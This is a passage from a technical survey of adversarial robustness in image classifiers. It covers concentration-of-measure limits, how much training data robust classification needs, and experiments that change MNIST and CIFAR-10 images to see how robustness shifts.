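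However, Pal and colleagues also assume that the data keep a distance of at least ε from the surface of the ball. This assumption alone confines the data to a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume. We therefore learn little from the theorem about classes whose regions take up much of the ball, only how little of its own region a class can fill.

Without this assumption, robust classes can be large. Suppose two classes fill a cube with sides of 1, except for an empty slab 0.1 thick across the middle. Each class takes up 45% of the cube in any number of dimensions, and a flat boundary through the middle of the slab withstands every change smaller than 0.05, which is tiny compared with typical distances in the cube. Withstanding larger changes requires localization. By the cube theorem, either class can withstand changes of length ε only if its density reaches the order of exp(2πε²) somewhere.

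Localization is not sufficient for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. For each class k there must be a set S_k such that

- at least 1 − δ of the class lies in S_k, and
- at most γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets.

Some classifier then has an error of at most δ + γ under attacks with budget ε. It assigns a point to a class if the point is within ε of that class's set and no other. The proof uses the distances between the sets but not their volumes. With δ = γ = 0, the second condition is essentially r-separation with r = ε. Unlike r-separation, the general condition allows a few examples to lie too close to another class.

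Two crossed slabs make a simple example. The input space is a cube in which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Class 1 is spread evenly over the points whose first coordinate is within 0.005 of zero, and class 2 over the points whose second coordinate is within 0.005 of zero. The slabs cross in the middle, where no classifier can tell the classes apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can exploit only examples near the crossing, and in any number of dimensions some classifier has an error under attack of at most 0.005 + 2 × 0.05, or 10.5%.

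Pal and colleagues also built an example on the sphere. Class 1 surrounds a chosen pole, with its distance from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. If the boundary runs along the edge of class 1, an attacker who can move points by up to 0.01 can push a tenth of class 1 across it. In 100 dimensions, almost none of class 2 is at risk, because nearly all of it is near the equator. The total error under attack is therefore about 5%. This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere, because class 1 has unbounded density at the pole.

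These results prove that robust classifiers exist but give no general way to find them, so they are compatible with Bubeck and colleagues' proof that finding one can take exponential time. Pal and colleagues do construct a classifier for the case where each class lies close to its own flat subspace. It represents an input as a combination of training images and classifies the input by which images the combination uses. On MNIST it was about 97% accurate. Its guarantees covered some changes larger than those randomized smoothing could certify, but computing its exact ℓ2 guarantee is impractical in high dimensions.

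### Measuring concentration on images

To find out whether concentration limits the robustness of real classifiers, researchers have looked for error regions that grow slowly. If such a region exists, a classifier could in principle be robust without making fewer errors.

Data on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction of greatest variance and cut off the 1% of images that lie farthest along it. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to this region is 6.59. A classifier could make all its errors there, so no one can prove, without some assumption about the classifier, that every classifier with 1% error on MNIST has an average distance to the nearest error below 6.59.

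| Error region on MNIST | Error rate | Average ℓ2 distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cut along the direction of greatest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Cut along a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The last row shows how much the position of the errors matters. The region there has a hundredth as many errors as the first but is almost eighty times closer to a typical image. The two distances for networks come from attacks, so the true distances may be smaller. Even so, the ordinary network is far from the limit set by concentration, and adversarial training brought the network much closer to it without reducing the error rate.

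A distance of 6.59 is also enough to turn some digits into others, because the two closest MNIST images of different classes are only 2.4 apart. So if an attack counts as successful whenever the classifier's answer differs from the original label, the gap between classes limits robustness on MNIST before concentration does.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) develops a general method. It has to deal with an unknown image distribution and infinitely many regions to search. With a finite sample, one could always choose tiny regions around 1% of the sampled images, but these regions would contain almost no new images.

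The method therefore searches only among simple regions. For ℓ∞ attacks, each region is everything outside a limited number of boxes, so enlarging the region means shrinking the boxes. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true concentration function if the numbers of images and boxes grow together at suitable rates.

On image benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the best robust models had much higher error in most settings than the minimum implied by concentration. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among regions on one side of a flat boundary, like the cuts through MNIST. For Gaussian data with equal spread in every direction, these regions grow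 the slowest.

Both methods search for any region that grows slowly and don't use the labels, so they don't check whether a classifier trained on the data could plausibly misclassify exactly those images. The true limit for realistic classifiers may therefore be stricter. Mahloujifar and colleagues also note that finding a classifier with the best possible error region may be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible.

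Fawzi and colleagues instead estimated limits using generators. They trained one with 100 latent variables on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10, measured how smooth each was, and compared the limit from their theorem with the robustness of trained networks. The table gives the size of change enough to alter the answer on a quarter of the images, as a share of the average length of an image vector.

| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
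|---|---|---|
| Limit for any classifier | 36% | 10% |
| Most robust network with ordinary training | 1.4% | 0.023% |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 0.20% |

On CIFAR-10, the limit was fifty times the robustness of even the adversarially trained network. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that the limit is too high, because they estimated the generator's smoothness cautiously. When they measured changes to the latent vector instead of the image, which doesn't require that estimate, the limit was only 2.4 to 6.4 times the networks' robustness. But latent changes alter meaningful properties such as an object's features or the lighting, so this comparison is weaker evidence about faint noise.

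The theorems therefore don't settle whether a robust classifier exists for photographs, and the limits researchers have estimated are too loose to explain why trained networks are fragile. The MNIST cut shows that a classifier could make the same number of errors and be far more robust if those errors all lay in one remote region. Trained networks instead have errors close to almost every image, but concentration of measure does not make this unavoidable on image data.

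## How much data a robust classifier needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, the available training examples may not contain enough information to find it. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given error rate. Depending on the distribution, the sample complexity of robust classification can be about the same as that of ordinary classification or exponentially larger.

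### Gaussian and two-valued data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared two simple types of data under ℓ∞ attacks. In the first, the classes are Gaussian clouds centred at θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d in d dimensions. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), so any single coordinate predicts the class poorly. But the d coordinates together are so informative that one training example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier. Its weights are the coordinates of that example, with their signs reversed if the example belongs to the negative class.

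These weights consist of θ plus noise. On an ordinary input, the effects of the noise mostly cancel out. An attacker instead chooses the sign of each change based on the weight it affects, so that the effects add up. This lowers the score, which averages d without an attack, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.8εσd. Because σ grows with the number of dimensions, an attack with a fixed ε defeats the classifier once there are enough dimensions. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so resisting the attack requires n of order ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

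For example, suppose the data has 3,072 dimensions, the class means differ by 2 in every coordinate, σ is 3.7 and the budget is 0.5. A classifier learned from one example typically has an error of about 0.005% without an attack and 98% under attack. The error under attack falls to 36% with three examples, 4% with five and 0.02% with ten.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever kind of classifier it produces. If θ is random and there are fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the error under attack is close to 50%. With so few examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of θ is only about √n/σ from zero. An attacker who can change each coordinate by more than this can subtract the whole estimate from an input, which leaves the learner no information for telling the classes apart.

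In the second type of data, every coordinate is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with a probability slightly above one half. This resembles Nakkiran's lists, except that the learner does not know the pattern. As before, one example is enough for accuracy, but linear classifiers need up to about √d times as many for robustness.

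Here a non-linear classifier does not need the extra data. As with Nakkiran's lists, it first uses a threshold to round every value to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1. The classifier then makes the same errors with and without an attack, and one training example is enough in either case. Thresholding cannot restore Gaussian data, because a slightly altered value is as plausible as the original.

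### Digits and photographs in 2018

Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so Schmidt and colleagues expected thresholding to help. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(1 − x − ε), where x is a pixel's brightness. The first removes small changes to black pixels, and the second does the same for white pixels. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, it was nearly as robust as the best existing models even without adversarial training. The original network could have learned these filters, so the new layer built in knowledge about the data without adding capacity.

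The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was 87%, so it generalised well except under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% and differed little between training and test images.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on smaller samples of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack took considerably more training images than reaching it without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

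### When the gap exceeds the budget

In the Gaussian model, even the best classifier makes more errors when it is attacked than when it is not. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, asked whether robustness still takes more data when some linear classifier makes no errors under attack.

A robust classifier needs more data than a merely accurate one if the gap between the classes is only just wide enough for the attacker's budget. Any flat boundary that separates the classes is accurate, but only one is also robust. Its orientation depends on examples at the edge of each class, and the number of these needed to find it grows with the number of dimensions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution of this kind on which its average error under attack is at least of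 order d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training examples. An SVM's ordinary error on the same data is of order 1/n. Ignoring constants, reaching 1% error under attack in 3,072 dimensions would take at least about 300,000 examples.

The number of examples needed doesn't depend on d if the gap is much larger than the budget. Suppose the classes can still be separated with a margin of γ after the attacker has moved every example as far as the budget allows, and let Δ be the diameter of the region the moved examples can occupy. The error under attack is then at most of order (Δ/γ)²/n. If Δ is 20 times γ, reaching 1% error takes about 40,000 examples in any number of dimensions, again ignoring constants.

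The algorithm that achieves this is a simple form of adversarial training. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the training examples once. For each example, it computes the most harmful change within the budget, which is easy for a linear classifier. If the classifier mislabels the changed example, the algorithm adds that example to the weights if it belongs to the positive class and subtracts it if it belongs to the negative class.

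For linear classifiers, the relevant gap is between the convex hulls of the classes rather than the gap that r-separation measures. The result therefore gives no guarantee for photographs, which linear classifiers separate poorly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the upper bound to kernel classifiers, but the margin must then be large in the space that the kernel defines.

### An exponential gap

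With non-linear boundaries, even a wide gap between the classes does not limit how many examples a robust classifier needs. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed data for which an accurate classifier is trivial to learn but a robust one takes exponentially many examples. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each randomly +1 or −1, and a function φ determines the label from them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

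A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of only δ. The other coordinates are then useful only to a learner that knows φ. A robust classifier does exist, which rounds those coordinates to +1 or −1 and applies φ, so it withstands every ℓ2 change smaller than 1.

The function φ can assign any labels to the 2^(d−1) combinations, so the labels in the training set carry no information about the labels of the other combinations. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner is right half the time on a combination missing from the training set.

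For n training examples, Prach and Lampert set the number of dimensions, d, to log₂ n + 7, rounded up. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, this gives 23 dimensions and 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so the average robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.6%. Unlimited computation would not help here, unlike in the task that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, where a modest amount of data determines a robust classifier but finding it takes too much computation.

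The result is an average over all functions, most of which have no pattern to learn. If φ depended only on the first coordinate, a learner that tried simple rules first would need only a few examples. The amount of data needed to train a robust classifier on photographs therefore depends on how regularly their robust features relate to their classes.

Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound. Suppose all inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1 and some classifier withstands every ℓ∞ change up to δ. Labelling each input by its nearest training example then gives an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at a budget of δ/2, provided there are at least

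37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training examples, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up.

The proof divides the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of at most δ. With this many examples, a new input has at least a 99% chance of falling in a box that contains a training example. That example is within δ of the input and has the same label, because examples of different classes are at least 2δ apart. If an attacker moves the input by less than δ/2, it is still less than 1.5δ from that example and more than 1.5δ from every example of another class.

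Both bounds grow exponentially with d, although the lower bound is for ℓ2 attacks and the upper bound is for ℓ∞ attacks. For MNIST, with δ = 0.37 (half the measured gap), the formula gives a requirement of more than 10³⁷⁵ examples. That number is far too high for data that occupy a small part of the cube. Prach and Lampert estimated that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28, based on the distances between its images and their nearest neighbours. Even in 28 dimensions, a training set would need at least 10³¹ images to contain one within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 of a typical new image.

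### Training-set size on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested how the number of training images affects 1-Lipschitz networks, whose class scores, taken together, never change by more than the input does, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a network's robustness can be proved with almost no extra computation. If the highest score exceeds the next by more than √2·ε, no change to the input of length up to ε can alter the predicted class. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly with such a lead, and it never exceeds the true robust accuracy.

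At a budget of 36/255, or 0.14, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points, reaching 62% with the full set. Prach and Lampert kept the amount of computation the same by making more passes through the smaller sets. Increasing computation on a fixed set of images helped much less.

They suggest that the distance to the nearest training image may explain this pattern. With an intrinsic dimension of 28, doubling the number of images shortens this distance by only 2.4%, and halving it takes about 270 million times as many images.

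One of the networks reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, which counts against the view that today's networks are too small to fit the training set robustly. But Prach and Lampert point out that fitting 50,000 images does not show that a network could fit the whole distribution, which is the subject of the conjecture by Li, Jin and colleagues.

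### Useful directions with little variance

Prach and Lampert also looked in CIFAR-10 for a counterpart to the tiny last coordinate of their construction. They computed the principal components of the images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only certain components and trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on those.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network: test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network: certified, training | 1-Lipschitz network: certified, test |
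|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variance, but a standard network reached 85% accuracy with them. With just the last 1,024, which contain 0.02% of the variance, it still reached 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. Robust classification from these components was impossible, even on the training images.

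The combination of components 1–16 and 513–3,072 behaves most like the artificial data. Components 1–16 vary enough for robust classification but generalise poorly, while components 513–3,072 generalise well but are easy to attack.

However, the low-variance components don't explain most of the full dataset's difficulty. Without them, a standard network was still 91% accurate, and certified robust accuracy was still only 61%. This 30-point gap must therefore arise mainly within the first 512 components.

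### Generated images and current robust accuracy

Researchers now enlarge the CIFAR-10 training set with images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares results for the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
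| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.3% |

The networks and the length of training differ, so not all of the improvement comes from the images. Even so, the returns diminish, with the first million images adding about 9 points and the next 19 million only about 3.

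The diffusion models in this method learn only from the same 50,000 photographs, so the generated images contain no new observations. Yet they help a great deal, which suggests that the original photographs already held information about robust classification that adversarial training had failed to extract. Huang and colleagues extracted slightly more of it by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations, which raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without generated images and from 71.3% to 72.0% with 50 million.

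Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.7% with a larger network and hundreds of millions of generated images. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted the loss under attack to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. A, B, α and β are further constants to be fitted, and both B and E rise as the quality of the generated images falls.

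The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then used to train large models.

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the limit to attacks that change what people see. Three of them examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. If people would recognise all the images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked images would be about 90%. The researchers judged 727 images invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable, and some of these now showed a different animal or vehicle. The network's robust accuracy on the remaining test images was 79.5%.

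The 90% limit does not apply to every possible classifier. Half the gap between CIFAR-10 classes is more than three times the budget, so a classifier could give every attacked image its original label. But its labels for the invalid images would have to differ from the ones people would give.

Some recent progress did not come from data. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) raised the 73.7% network to 75.3% without retraining it. They replaced internal values close to their average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. This also blocks some of the gradients that attacks follow, so part of the gain may come from making the network harder to attack in the test. Both figures exceed the 72.0% that Huang and colleagues reached in 2026.

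### Models trained on billions of images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are changed. On average, it was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters.

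However, the models with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of ten times as many parameters was still 12.5 points. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the effect of data amounts to only about 2 points. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not surpass it.

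These results concern a different kind of robustness. The changes included shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions. Many are plainly visible, and none uses the model's gradients to find inputs it misclassifies. The study shows that larger datasets do not by themselves make models much more reliable on altered images, but it does not measure how close typical images are to the decision boundary.

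### What more data leaves unchanged

More data can overcome the vulnerability caused by some data structures but not others. If an attacker can move examples of different classes to the same point, no amount of data can prevent the resulting errors. In other cases, enough data does lead to a robust classifier, but the amount depends on the structure. The Gaussian model requires √d times as many examples as non-robust classification, while Prach and Lampert's construction requires exponentially many.

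More data may also fail to make a classifier robust because training tends to produce a fragile one, as in the cluster model of Frei and colleagues and on the synthetic faces of Richardson and Weiss. In the closely related model of Li, Pan and colleagues, cluster labels improved robustness but more examples did not.

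## Experiments that change the data and keep the task

Adversarial training works much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but we can't tell from comparing the two which property of the data is responsible. The images differ in size, colour, content and the distribution of their pixel values, and researchers usually attack them with different perturbation budgets. A better test is to change one dataset while keeping its labels and recognisable content, then train new networks on the result. The experiments below all use images, so they don't show whether the results hold for text, malware or tabular data.

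### Same accuracy, different robustness

A reversible change to the data can affect robustness without affecting the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Accuracy is unaffected because a classifier can undo the change and then classify as before. Robustness can differ because the change alters the distances between inputs while the attacker's budget stays the same.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give an example with data spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The label depends on whether the first coordinate is above ½, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the answer only for the share 2ε of inputs whose first coordinate is within ε of ½. Rearranging the points can make the label depend instead on whether the sum of all d coordinates is above d/2. A perfect classifier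 still exists, but the attacker can now shift the sum by dε, while the sum's standard deviation is only √(d/12). In 3,072 dimensions with a budget of 8/255, the share of vulnerable inputs rises from 6% to almost 100%.

They also compared data spread evenly over a cube with data spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a classifier that labels every clean input correctly. In the cube, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 succeeds on at least 94% of inputs. In the ball, with 3,072 dimensions, an attack with a budget of 0.09 succeeds on 97%. Ding and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the difference between the two datasets, since CIFAR-10 images are distributed more like the ball.

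However, the ball is much smaller than the cube. Two random points are about 1.4 apart in the ball and 22.6 apart in the cube, so the ball's budget is a larger share of the typical distance (6%, compared with 2% in the cube). The comparison therefore doesn't show that data in a cube are more robust relative to scale.

Real images are not spread evenly over either shape. When Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, they could train a network whose error under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 was provably at most 3.0%. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.7%.

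### Smoothing and saturation

CIFAR-10 images have many intermediate pixel values, which MNIST digits mostly lack. Ding and colleagues made each dataset more like the other in this respect. To smooth a digit, they blurred it and then took the brighter of the original and blurred values at each pixel, which surrounds the strokes with a grey halo. To saturate a photograph, they replaced each value x with

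½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level makes every pixel value 0 or 1. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16.

They trained and tested networks on each version separately, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for the photographs.

| Images | Ordinary training: accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
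|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
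| CIFAR-10, infinite level | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Saturating the photographs to level 16 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only 2 points but raised robust accuracy by 36 points. Smoothing the digits lowered robust accuracy and hardly changed ordinary accuracy.

The formula suggests why. At level 16, values of 0.45 and 0.55 move to 0.125 and 0.875, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can no longer make them indistinguishable. Values of 0.8 and 0.9 end up only 0.017 apart, which is within the budget, so a robust network can't rely on the difference, although an ordinary one can still use it. This fits the last two rows of the table, where robust accuracy at level 16 is nearly equal to ordinary accuracy on fully saturated images. The robust network seems to use little more than whether each value is above or below one half.

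According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, the original CIFAR-10 images are already far enough apart for a robust classifier of those images to exist at this budget, so saturation must have made such a classifier easier to learn.

### Which property of the images changed?

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that saturation limits the changes an attacker can make, since a pixel that is already black can only get brighter. Full saturation shrinks the volume of permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of nearly 2^3,000. But they rejected this explanation because letting the attacker move pixels below 0 or above 1 lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points on the rounded digits and by at most 0.3 points on the other versions.

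The second possible explanation was that saturation moves the classes apart. To measure this, they took the images closest to other classes and averaged the ℓ2 distances to their nearest neighbours in those classes. This distance generally rose and fell with robust accuracy. To test whether it caused the changes in robust accuracy, they shrank the pixel values of original and rounded digits towards mid-grey until the distance matched that of smoothed digits.

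| Distance between classes (ℓ2) | Smoothed digits | Original digits, shrunk | Rounded digits, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Robust accuracy differs by up to 9 points at the same average ℓ2 distance, so that distance can't fully explain robustness. Part of the reason may be that the attacks used the ℓ∞ norm. Even in the last row, the two pixel values of the shrunken rounded digits are 0.79 apart, so thresholding can undo any change smaller than 0.395, and the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Thresholding can't restore the grey halos of the smoothed digits in the same way.

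Larger networks did not remove the differences. On the original CIFAR-10 images, making the network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on the training images from 50% to 90% but lowered it on the test images from 45.5% to 43.2%.

Gamma correction, an ordinary photographic adjustment, can change measured robustness. It replaces each pixel value x with x^γ, which brightens the image if γ is below 1. Ding and colleagues tried γ from 0.6 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy after ordinary training hardly changed, but both clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely. With γ = 0.6, the difference between pixel values of 0.1 and 0.2 grows to 0.13, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 shrinks to 0.06, but the attacker's budget is the same for both. Two collections of images of the same objects under different lighting could therefore give different results for the same training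 method.

Changing a dataset can also make it harder to classify but easier to classify robustly. On small images of clothing, ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced each image to its outlines, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3%, because the outlines contain less information, but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

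### Enlarging the digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. With b = 2, each digit has 3,136 values instead of 784. The enlargement multiplies every ℓ2 distance between two digits by b, but doesn't change their content, their labels or the number of independent directions in which they vary.

They proved that enlarging the digits also multiplies the best possible robustness by b. A classifier can average each block and then apply any classifier for the original digits. Averaging reduces a change of length η in the large image to at most η/b, so the large digits are at least b times as robust in ℓ2. They can't be more robust than that, because an attacker can take any successful change to an original digit and repeat its pixels, which makes the change b times as long.

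With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were nevertheless far more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to training, since enlarging the digits does not lower the limit for the best classifier. With adversarial training, the results matched the theorem, and the ℓ2 change needed for a given attack success rate roughly doubled each time the width and height doubled.

Duplicating pixels is a clean test of the number of pixels, but a poor model of higher resolution, because it adds none of the new detail that a real camera with more pixels would record. The network's filters also cover a smaller part of each enlarged digit, because Shafahi and colleagues adapted only the fully connected layer to the new size.

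They then compared images of digits with 3,136 values each to CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. The photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so dimension alone can't explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the photographs' greater complexity explains it, since their classes are more spread out. But this comparison has the original problem, because the datasets still differ in content, colours and pixel values.

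### The same photographs at four resolutions

To study real detail, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and 17,411 AI-generated images. For the AI-generated images, the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

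They first measured localization. For each class, they drew a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed

λ = −(ln V) / n,

where V is the volume of the box and n the number of values in an image. The typical side of the box has length e^(−λ). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The dishes and the generated images followed the same pattern. At these values of λ, the cube theorem guarantees no adversarial examples at the small distortions that succeed in practice.

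These estimates are rough. A box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and each seed class has only 300 photographs. The researchers therefore made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, but they warn that the copies do not faithfully represent the class. At 96 × 96 pixels, the 30,000 copies barely exceed the 27,648 dimensions, which tends to make the box too thin in some directions.

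Most of the shrinkage also applies to each collection as a whole. At the highest resolution, the typical side of the box around a single seed class was 55% as long as that of the box around all the seeds. For the generated images, it was 79%. Each class is localized, but largely in the same small region as the others, so we can learn little from these measurements about the separation between classes that robustness also requires.

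The researchers then trained 192 networks, one for every combination of dataset, resolution, network type and defence. Three of the network types were convolutional (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50), and the fourth put a small classifier on top of CLIP. Each network had either no defence or one of three: JPEG compression of the input, AI-based noise removal or adversarial training. The attack changed an image in small steps, with practically no limit on the total change, and stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

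They recorded the distortion that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. They measured this distortion as the mean squared change per value, which equals the squared ℓ2 length of the change divided by n. The table shows both measures for the most robust network at each resolution.

| Images | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Mean squared change, × 10⁻⁵ | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
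| Seeds | ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Dishes | Mean squared change, × 10⁻⁵ | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Dishes | ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Generated images | Mean squared change, × 10⁻⁵ | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Generated images | ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 6 to 22 between the lowest and highest resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. But the ℓ2 length of the change mostly increased, so by that measure the images at the highest resolution were farther from the boundary than those at the lowest.

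The mean squared change is the fairer measure because the ℓ2 length of the images themselves grows as pixels are added. If the extra pixels only repeated existing ones, the ℓ2 length of the necessary change would grow 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and the mean squared change would stay the same. In the experiments, the ℓ2 length grew only 1.3- to 2.6-fold. The networks therefore became more vulnerable relative to the size of the image, though an attacker limited to a fixed ℓ2 length would usually gain nothing from the higher resolution. Some less robust networks were exceptions, such as an undefended ResNet-50 on the generated images, for which the ℓ2 length fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

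Forcing a particular wrong answer took more distortion than causing just any error. For the seeds, the mean squared change, averaged over target classes, was 3.8 times as large at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times as large at the highest. The ratio also fell for the dishes, but not consistently for the generated images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that this ratio approaches 1 as dimensions are added if the data are spread out enough and each label's share of the input space stays fixed. Their localization measurements suggest that real images aren't spread out enough.

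The experiments don't show whether the data or the networks cause the effect of resolution. The classes are too localized for the theorems about spread-out data to explain it, and only deep networks were tested, so another kind of classifier might behave differently. Shrinking an image not only lowers its dimension but also removes detail that helps classification, and accuracy on clean images was typically lower at low resolution.

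The CLIP networks provide a partial check, because CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels and so always processes the same number of values. Without a defence, the mean squared change still fell by a factor of 6.5 for the dishes and 26 for the generated images, so the number of values the network processes can't be the whole cause. An attacker can make finer changes to a large image than to a small one that CLIP then enlarges. This may matter most for identifying generators, if their traces are faint and lie in fine detail.

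### Differences between classes

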